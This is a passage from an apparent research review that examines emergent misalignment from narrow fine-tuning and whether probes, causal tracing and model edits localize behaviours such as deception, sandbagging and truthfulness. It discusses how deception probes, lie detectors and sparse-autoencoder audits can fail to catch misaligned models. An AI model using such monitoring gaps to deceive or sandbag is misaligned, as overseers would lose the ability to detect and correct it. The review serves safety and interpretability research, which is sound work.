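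This agrees with earlier work. Turner and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning in models of up to 14 billion parameters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues did so in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Both groups used openly harmful text rather than insecure code, so the kind of data matters at least as much as the training method.

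Drake and Eberstadt suggest that harmful advice is closer to general misalignment than insecure code is, so training on it produces general misalignment even when the model has plenty of capacity. But their direct measure of this distance barely separated the two datasets. The LoRA experiments in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* offer some indirect support, since misalignment spread more readily to prompts that asked for the same kind of task than to prompts on the same topic. The eight standard questions ask for opinions and advice, which is much closer to answering medical questions than to writing code.

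The persona direction was also involved in the fully fine-tuned medical model. Removing that model's own persona direction from its activations cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had no such effect. Drake and Eberstadt then kept only the strongest singular directions of the weight update and gradually added more. Misalignment rose gradually too, and approached its full level only when they kept as many as 256 directions. A rank-1 adapter can produce the same kind of behaviour, but an analysis of only the first few directions of this full update would miss much of it.

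Pushing the medical model away from the persona during full fine-tuning had the opposite effect to blocking the persona in the insecure-code adapter. Over three seeds, misalignment after training rose from 19.2% to 28.4%, while a random push lowered it to 12.0%. Drake and Eberstadt take this as a sign that the persona plays a different role with openly harmful data. But the interventions also differed. In the code experiment, they removed all activation along the persona direction. In the medical experiment, they subtracted a fixed vector during training but not during the test, so a model that had learned to compensate would overshoot towards the persona. Running both interventions on both datasets, with both training methods, would separate these explanations.

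GPT-4o may be a counterexample to the insecure-code result, because insecure code does misalign it. Drake and Eberstadt point out that Wang and colleagues do not report whether their fine-tuning changed all the parameters. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* treats it as certain that OpenAI's public fine-tuning service trained only a few parameters, although the exact method was unknown. If so, Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o result is not evidence about full fine-tuning.

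### How robust is the effect itself?

Emergent misalignment is also unreliable under LoRA. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Drake and Eberstadt found at most about 2% misalignment from insecure code at every rank, with no peak at low rank. In Gemma-2-27B, a LoRA adapter doubled the rate of insecure code, but only 1.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for its control. Models like these can't be used to test whether full fine-tuning prevents the effect, because LoRA hardly produces it. The only other model in which they compared the methods on insecure code was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where a single seed gave 16 misaligned answers out of 400 with LoRA and one out of 160 with full fine-tuning.

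Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code in 12 open models. Only the two largest instruction-tuned models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds, while three others did with one seed. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 scored worse for alignment. The test compared average scores on 240 unfinished sentences, so it might not detect a change that affects only 3% of answers. Even so, models trained with LoRA also commonly learn insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

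They also found that misalignment usually appeared late in code training, after the model had learned most of the task. In one 671-billion-parameter run, the model had reached 93% of its final task performance by step 8 of 40 but was not yet misaligned. Comparing two methods after the same number of steps could therefore measure one before misalignment appears and the other after. Drake and Eberstadt partly addressed this by extending full fine-tuning to three passes through the data. None of the 800 answers was misaligned, but only 81 were coherent prose.

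Later work has cast doubt on the sharp transition that Turner and colleagues reported in rank-1 adapters, when the adapter's vector changed direction during training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained rank-1 and rank-32 adapters on risky financial advice and reproduced the misalignment. They saw an abrupt change of direction at about step 200, but it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers, and they saw many such changes later in training. They also found that about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent it from returning. Much of this protection disappeared when they made the safe answers as short as the harmful ones.

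Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning give similar rates of misalignment, as they did for bad medical advice, the models may misbehave in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models trained on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in the kinds of misbehaviour they showed, and the rates themselves depended on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning on each kind of behaviour would show whether the 25% and 22% rates reflect the same kinds of misbehaviour.

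## Does a probe on one layer show where a behaviour is produced?

A probe can show that a layer's activations contain information about a behaviour, but not that the layer produced this information or that later layers use it.

To train a probe, a researcher runs examples with and without the behaviour through the model and saves the residual stream at one layer, usually averaging over tokens to get one vector per example. The simplest probe is the difference between the average vectors of the two classes:

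θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe scores a new activation h as θᵀh. Logistic regression, the main alternative, fits the direction that best separates the two classes. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank examples the wrong way round.

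A layer sweep trains a probe at every layer and picks the layer with the best score on held-out examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Their deception probe compared activations on the same unfinished fact after a system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. Its AUROC was 1.000 at layers 12 and 13 and at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. They chose layer 12 because their rule took the earliest of the best layers, but the scores give almost no reason to prefer it to layer 20.

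### What the residual stream carries forward

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so anything layer 5 writes stays there unless a later block cancels it. Probe scores still vary between layers because other blocks write along the same direction, making the signal harder or easier to detect.

Suppose layer 5 adds +1 along some direction for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. An attention head in layer 10 reads this value and triggers a refusal. Unrelated, normally distributed activity along the same direction has a standard deviation of 1 until layer 20 cancels most of it. Layer 25 then adds much more unrelated activity.

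| Layers | Standard deviation of unrelated activity | AUROC of a probe along this direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 20 to 24 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 25 onwards | 2 | 0.76 |

A sweep of probes across the layers would pick layer 20, although layer 5 wrote the signal and layer 10 used it. Deleting the signal at layer 20 would not stop the refusal, because layer 10 had already triggered it.

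### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by using information other than the property of interest. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a test for this and applies it to probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. The test gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. The model can't have encoded these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

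| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network was not meaningfully better than the linear probe at the real task, but it was far better at memorising. Layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its accuracy may be higher only because the identity of each word is easier to read from layer 1.

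*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag, and the task no longer resembles language. This objection limits what a selectivity score means, but some control is still better than none. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), research on safety directions has mostly lacked such controls. That paper compares its own directions with random directions and with directions made from shuffled labels.

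### Removing the probed information

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and measured how the model's predictions changed. They trained a linear classifier on BERT's final-layer activations, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

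BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any removal. The table shows four of the six properties they tested.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
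| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The model clearly relied on parts of speech but did not need phrase boundaries, even though a probe could predict them with 85% accuracy. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much damage removing the property caused. The result for grammatical relations is less informative than it looks, because removing them meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions at this layer, and deleting any 738 destroys nearly all the information there.

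A null result here applies only to the layer and task tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in the network, as the head in layer 10 does in the example above. When they instead hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

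The probe may also have found the wrong direction at the right layer. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but patching the whole activation had an effect that varied by layer.

### The best layers for reading and for steering

Bajwa and Poesio also looked for the five neighbouring layers where adding a behaviour's direction had the most effect. Deception was the only behaviour for which these included the best layer for reading it.

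| Behaviour | Best layer for reading | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Recognising high-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

The steering score measured whether the model changed its yes-or-no answer about whether a transcript showed the behaviour. When the steered model wrote its own replies, a judge model detected little change in most tests. The layers in the right-hand column therefore affect how the model judges a transcript, but they may not be the layers that make it deceive or flatter someone.

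Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found the opposite order in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where probing worked best at early layers and intervention worked best at late ones. They studied how the model represents its conversation partner's expertise, using 28 synthetic dialogues that never state it. A probe distinguished four levels of expertise with 79% accuracy at layer 8 of 80, but accuracy fell to near chance (25%) by layer 40. They then took the difference in activations between dialogues with partners of different expertise and added it at a single layer. On a scale where 1 means that a probe at the last layer responded as if the partner had been swapped, adding the difference at layer 8 had an effect of 0.01, compared with 0.86 at layer 36.

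Some of this rise is built into the measure, because a patch near the last layer has fewer layers after it that could overwrite it. The added difference also contained everything else that distinguished the two dialogues. The model's output gives more convincing evidence that the layer 8 representation did little by itself. Patches at layer 8 changed almost none of the five most likely next tokens, while late patches changed about a third.

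A third study shows how the gap between the best layer for reading a behaviour and the best layer for steering it can be overstated. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered three models that process text, sound and images towards expressing emotions. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, emotion was easiest to read at layer 27. They report that steering worked about 26 times better in the middle of the network, but that figure compares injecting the direction at four layers with injecting it at one. When they injected it at only one layer at a time, the probability that a classifier assigned to joy rose by 0.15 at layer 18 and 0.02 at layer 27, and even the larger effect was not clearly different from zero. A weak effect at layer 27 is unsurprising because it is the last of 28 layers, so no later block can respond to the change.

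### When the layer changes a safety verdict

Probes trained to detect harmful prompts can detect different things at different layers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, while one at layer 8 scored only 0.643. The layer 8 probe scored higher (0.866) at separating two collections of harmless text, so it was largely detecting topics. An auditor who used only layer 8 might have concluded that the model barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

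Choosing the layer by validation score doesn't always prevent this. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two published types of lie detector, but at those layers both were close to chance on most tests. Later layers were not consistently better. Moving the first detector from layer 4 to layer 22 raised its AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 on one test but lowered it from 0.520 to 0.170 on another, where it now mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

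A sharp peak in a sweep can also be misleading. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) probed open models for signs that they can recognise a test. For Gemma 3 12B, the best layer was 46 in the base model and 16 in the instruction-tuned version. In the instruction-tuned version, AUROC peaked at 0.81 but averaged 0.51 across all layers. The paper interprets such a gap as a sign that the signal is confined to certain layers, but picking the highest of 47 noisy scores would also produce a gap. Testing the chosen layer on new examples would help separate the two explanations.

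A high score at every layer doesn't show where a behaviour is produced either. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.965 throughout the network for its deception probe, but acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template of the deceptive examples rather than deception.

Sometimes the choice of layer hardly matters. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested detectors across the layers of 12 models and found that performance varied little across layers in three model families. In Qwen2.5, detectors based on a single direction fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, but another type of detector stayed above 0.95 at the same layers, so those layers did contain the information that the single-direction detectors missed.

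The strongest evidence that layer choice is a minor issue comes from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, in which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B and analysed why some performed better than others. The layer explained 2.7% of the variation in performance, and the wording of the honest and deceptive training prompts explained 70.6%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 5.8% and 71.0%. However, the Gemma probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so the result is little evidence of how probes on very early layers perform. It suggests that, among reasonable layers, the training examples deserve more attention than the choice of layer.

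A probe can perform poorly at a layer even when the information it needs is there. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they tested it on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, its AUROC was only 0.606. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869 at the same layer, so the information was available and the first probe had learned the wrong direction. Restricting the role-play probe to about 14 directions raised its AUROC to 0.832, but they needed labelled sandbagging examples to choose those directions.

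*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where the direction that detected truth across the widest range of examples was not the best one for steering the output. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, while a probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. But steering along that probe's direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, and directions specific to one kind of truth steered better.

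For monitoring, one remedy is to use several layers instead of one. The deception detectors built in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) combine six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. This makes detection less dependent on the choice of a single layer, but it reveals even less about where the behaviour arises.

### Features that fine-tuning adds

A probe finds only what its labels describe. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of feature directions without labels. It converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

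z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

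Training and labelling a dictionary takes a lot of work, so researchers may want to reuse the original model's dictionary after fine-tuning. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested whether such a dictionary captures what LoRA changes. The study trained adapters of rank 4 to 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 general instructions. It then ran the original and adapted models on the same prompts and computed the differences between their activations at six layers. It passed these differences through Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for the original model with 16,384 features per layer.

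The old dictionary's reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of the difference, so an output of all zeros, with an error of 1, would have been closer. New autoencoders trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on unseen prompts. More than 99% of their features had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every feature in the old dictionary. Prasanth K concludes that LoRA creates features that the old dictionary doesn't fully capture, leaving a "monitoring gap".

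The reconstruction test is harsher than a real audit because Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole activations, not differences. For example, if fine-tuning raises an activation h from 8 to 9, an autoencoder with one feature that outputs 5 + ReLU(h − 5) reconstructs both values perfectly. Given only the difference, 1, it outputs 5, an error four times the size of the input. The old dictionary could therefore fail this test without missing any feature. A fairer test would pass both full activations through it and subtract one reconstruction from the other.

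The low cosines are also hard to interpret. The paper compares the average best match of 0.071 with an expected value of about zero for random vectors, but the best of 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.066, almost exactly the median in the study. The new features may be unrelated to the old ones, but features that the new autoencoder never uses would also give this figure, because they would stay near their random starting directions. Prasanth K notes that the study has no baseline comparing two autoencoders trained on the original model, used one random seed, and tested adapters that left the model's answers unchanged. The study also did not test full fine-tuning, so it can't show that the gap is specific to LoRA.

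An audit could still miss a harmful feature that fine-tuning adds along a new direction. The old dictionary has no entry for it, so the auditor sees either nothing or a misleading mixture of familiar features. The overall reconstruction error might not reveal it either. If the change is a tenth as long as the activation and perpendicular to it, missing the change completely adds an error of only about 1% of the activation's squared length.

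A feature dictionary trained on the original model can still detect harmful fine-tuning that strengthens a feature the model already had. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o seems to be an example, since amplifying it also made the original model misaligned. Finding such a feature is useful evidence of a problem, but fine-tuning may have added something harmful even if the dictionary reveals no such feature.

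## Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is stored?

A probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, so researchers often edit the location it picked out. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the usual argument in four steps. Researchers find a candidate location with a probe or some other method, record the activations there, edit them, and check whether the model's outputs change as expected. If they do, the researchers count this as evidence that the behaviour is located there. But that conclusion follows only if the same kind of edit would have failed elsewhere, which the four steps do not test.

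### Causal tracing

The best-known example concerns facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the city of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves every activation.
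2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean activation at one token and one layer.

The tracing effect for that token and layer is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

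Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The researchers also restored activations while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restorations at the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those at higher layers kept most of theirs. This pattern did not appear when the attention outputs were held instead. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token.

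### The ROME edit

To test this conclusion, they built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by changing the second MLP matrix, W, in one chosen layer. They treat W as a memory. It receives a key k, the neuron activations that identify a subject, and returns a value v, which carries information about that subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. To find the key k\*, run the model on texts with random openings that end in "Space Needle", and average the neuron activations at the last token.
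2. To find the value v\*, search for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect along directions that are common in other keys. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, as in a rank-1 adapter. For example, let W and C both be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, with k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (3, 1). The new matrix is [[3, 0], [1, 1]]. It returns (3, 1) for k\* and leaves the output for the key (0, 1) unchanged, but for the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps k\*, it returns (1.8, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

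After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL ranked the new answer above the original for essentially every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. It still ranked the right answer higher for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that these MLPs store the facts.

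The same paper conjectures that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that layer 18 can hold the fact, but not that it held the fact before the edit.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, and averages can match even if tracing gives no information about which layer to edit for a particular fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method, MEMIT, make their edits.

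For each fact, they applied ROME at nine different layers and compared two scores. The first was the share of the lost probability that restoring the activations around that layer recovered:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

The second was the gain in the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible gain:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

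If facts are easiest to edit where they are stored, the tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised that only to 94.8%.

These percentages should be interpreted cautiously because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from failures at layer 28, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But the high scores at the other layers are also evidence against the usual argument, since edits worked at layers where tracing had found almost nothing.

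Hase and colleagues also tried tasks and methods where edits were more likely to fail. They erased facts, strengthened them, and made the model give the answer it had given in the corrupted run, using ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

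They conclude that tracing shows which activations carry the fact to the output, whereas editing shows where a change in the weights would best alter the output. Since every block adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override the contributions of several others. They hypothesise that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this would be surprising, because swapping layers at random badly damages a transformer. Meng and colleagues had cited earlier work for almost the opposite premise, that the order of layers matters little.

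An example in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) fits the idea of overriding. Before editing, no sign of Elon Musk's birthplace, South Africa, appeared among a model's ten most likely tokens until layer 39. After a ROME edit changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the most likely token at layer 24. The edit produced the intended answer, but the model processed it differently from the original fact. One example can't show how common this is.

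### Truthfulness edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch tested the argument on a behaviour instead of a fact. They repeated an earlier experiment called inference-time intervention (ITI) on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of its 32 layers). The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

ITI trains a probe on each head's output to separate truthful from false answers, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes an answer, ITI shifts each selected head's activations in the direction from their average for false answers to their average for truthful ones. Wang and Veitch scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two scores, so a model could not do well just by avoiding the question.

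Edits at the selected heads did much better than edits at 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random edits often had no visible effect. This is weaker evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads than it looks, because the probes and the edits both depend on the same activations. Where a probe performs badly, the difference between the averages is also a noisy estimate, so the edit may fail because its direction is poor and not because the head is a bad place to intervene.

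To remove this problem, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained on pairs of truthful and false answers with an objective called IPO, which makes the truthful answer more likely relative to the false one, up to a set margin. They restricted training to particular heads by rewriting a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

An attention block joins the outputs of its heads into one vector o, multiplies it by a matrix W = [W₁ … W₃₂], and adds the result to the residual stream. A rank-1 adapter changes W to W + baᵀ, which adds

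⟨a, o⟩b

to the residual stream. The vector b can't be divided among the heads, because W has already mixed their outputs. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced b with W times a new vector c, so the adapter adds

⟨a, o⟩Wc = ⟨a, o⟩(W₁c₁ + … + W₃₂c₃₂)

Each piece c_h edits the output of head h with strength ⟨a, o⟩. Setting c_h to zero for all but the chosen heads confines the edit to those heads.

With these optimised edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as an adapter that could use all the heads. But the random sets often did just as well, including sets that had seemed useless with ITI. Wang and Veitch then sampled 24 single heads at random and optimised an edit at each. Five were as effective as the adapter on all heads, and none of the five had high probing accuracy. If that proportion held across the model, about 200 heads would work equally well, though with a sample of 24 the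 true number could easily be half or double that.

The experiment has two limitations. Wang and Veitch describe their benchmark as fine-tuning the entire model, but it was a rank-1 adapter on the attention output matrices, so it does not show what full fine-tuning could achieve. The edits are also less local than they seem. The restriction applies only to c, so the strength of the edit, which the vector a sets, can still depend on every head in the layer. A single-head edit has 128 trainable numbers in c_h and 4,096 in a. Repeating the test with a constant strength, an option Wang and Veitch mention, would show how much this dependence matters.

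Optimisation may also be too powerful, because it could teach the model a new way to be truthful instead of acting on the one it has. If an optimised edit can create a behaviour almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence of where the original behaviour came from. The simple ITI edit uses only differences that a head already carries, which is a reason to prefer it as a test but also makes it nearly a repeat of the probe. It confirms that the head's activations differ between truthful and false answers, which the probe had already shown.

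### Control, necessity and uniqueness

A successful edit shows that some change at a location is sufficient to alter the behaviour. A localization claim usually implies more, which might be that the location is necessary, so the behaviour fails without it, or unique, so no other location would do.

Suppose a model refuses a request when h₁ + h₂ + h₃ exceeds 0.5. h₁ and h₂ are both 1 on harmful prompts, and h₃ is 0 on every prompt.

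| Change on a harmful prompt | Sum | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Yes |
| Set h₁ to 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Set h₁ and h₂ to 0 | 0 | No |
| Set h₁ to −2 | −1 | No |
| Set h₃ to −2 | 0 | No |

Editing either h₁ or h₃ can stop the refusal, so each is sufficient for control, but neither is necessary. Normally, h₃ plays no part in refusal, so a safety team that monitored only h₃ would learn nothing about when the model refuses.

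Wang and Veitch make the same point about monitoring. Checking a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads requires knowing that those heads are unique, or at least necessary. A successful edit is evidence for localization only in the trivial sense that the behaviour can be changed from the edited location.

### Facts planted in known weights

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so some researchers plant facts in weights they choose. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did this with the personal details of invented people in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, and let training on the text about a group change only that group's weights. They then applied several unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model forget specific information.

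On email addresses in the smaller model, the strongest existing method, SimNPO, suppressed the answers almost as well as a method that was given the storage location. SimNPO changed some of the weights that stored the addresses, but its changes separated those weights from the others with an AUROC of only 0.515, close to chance. The location of this successful edit therefore showed almost nothing about where the addresses were stored.

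The same experiment gives the best evidence that finding the right location helps. The method with access to the true location kept more of the information it was meant to keep, and fewer of the forgotten email addresses came back after further training. However, SimNPO resisted this recovery equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. Randomly scattered weights may also be a poor model of natural storage, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store information in such separate places.

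Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Storage Is Not Strategy* that accurately locating a fact may not identify the best place to intervene. They planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of parameters, and a score for locating the facts reached an AUROC of 0.981. They then trained the model to forget 36 facts by changing either a LoRA adapter or the model's own weights. Changing the adapter worked better for 35 facts, but the storage location matched the better place to intervene for only 17.

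The figure of 17 is close to chance, possibly because the adapter almost always worked better. If the facts were split evenly between the two locations, that alone would produce agreement in about half the cases. The result therefore shows that adapters were the better tool for this unlearning method wherever the fact was stored, but not that storage is irrelevant when choosing between two layers of the same kind.

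### When later layers compensate

A researcher can test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour by ablating it, which means removing its output or replacing it with output from an unrelated prompt. Later layers often make up for part of the loss, an effect known as self-repair, so the behaviour may survive even if the component normally contributes to it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. They distinguished a layer's direct effect (what its output adds to the predicted token's score) from its total effect (how much that score changes when the layer is ablated). When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP layers normally lower the leading token's score, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In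 the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair after ablating individual attention heads, across several model families and on general text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and ablating a useful head sometimes raised the score.

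Possibly 30% of this repair came from normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the model scales up everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution, even though no other component responds.

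Researchers disagree about whether the rest of the repair comes from backup components that switch on. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a dormant backup head in GPT-2 Small, which was tested on naming the person who receives an object. The head's contribution to the right name rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the main heads were removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most apparent backups are counterweights that always oppose the main signal. If a neuron adds 1 to a score and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, deleting the first lowers the score by only 0.6, which looks like a 40% repair even though nothing has switched on.

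A single deletion can't separate these explanations, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually. Using true and false statements, they moved the one or two most important neurons in each of four models in steps from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement. A backup's response should stay flat and then rise, while a counterweight's should change in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion, and 52 of these were counterweights. The components had all been chosen because they write words related to truth or falsehood, so dormant backups may still exist elsewhere.

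On either account, a weak ablation result shows only that the model can partly function without a component, not that the component is unimportant in the intact model. In the simplest case, shown in the table above, setting h₁ to zero changes nothing because h₂ is enough. Ablating both together reveals what they do, but a researcher has to know which components to pair.

### What tracing and probing still show

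Causal tracing still gave useful guidance about which token position and type of component to edit, even though it could not identify the best MLP layer for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing the importance of MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. ROME does work better at that token than at others, and in editing experiments, MLP weights were also better targets than attention weights. When Meng and colleagues edited late attention layers instead, the model tended to repeat the new answer without generalising. The evidence about token position rests on averages, though, and Hase and colleagues note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger.

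The heads that ITI selected may also be slightly special, since they gave somewhat better multiple-choice scores than random heads even with optimised edits, although the advantage was smaller than with the simple edits. These scores compare the probabilities that the model assigns to prewritten answers. A model can assign a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still write something different when it answers freely. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads could matter for what the model "knows" without having any special control over what it writes, but they don't regard the small difference as rigorous evidence of localisation even in that narrower sense.

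## Do localized edits last, and what does that say about storage?

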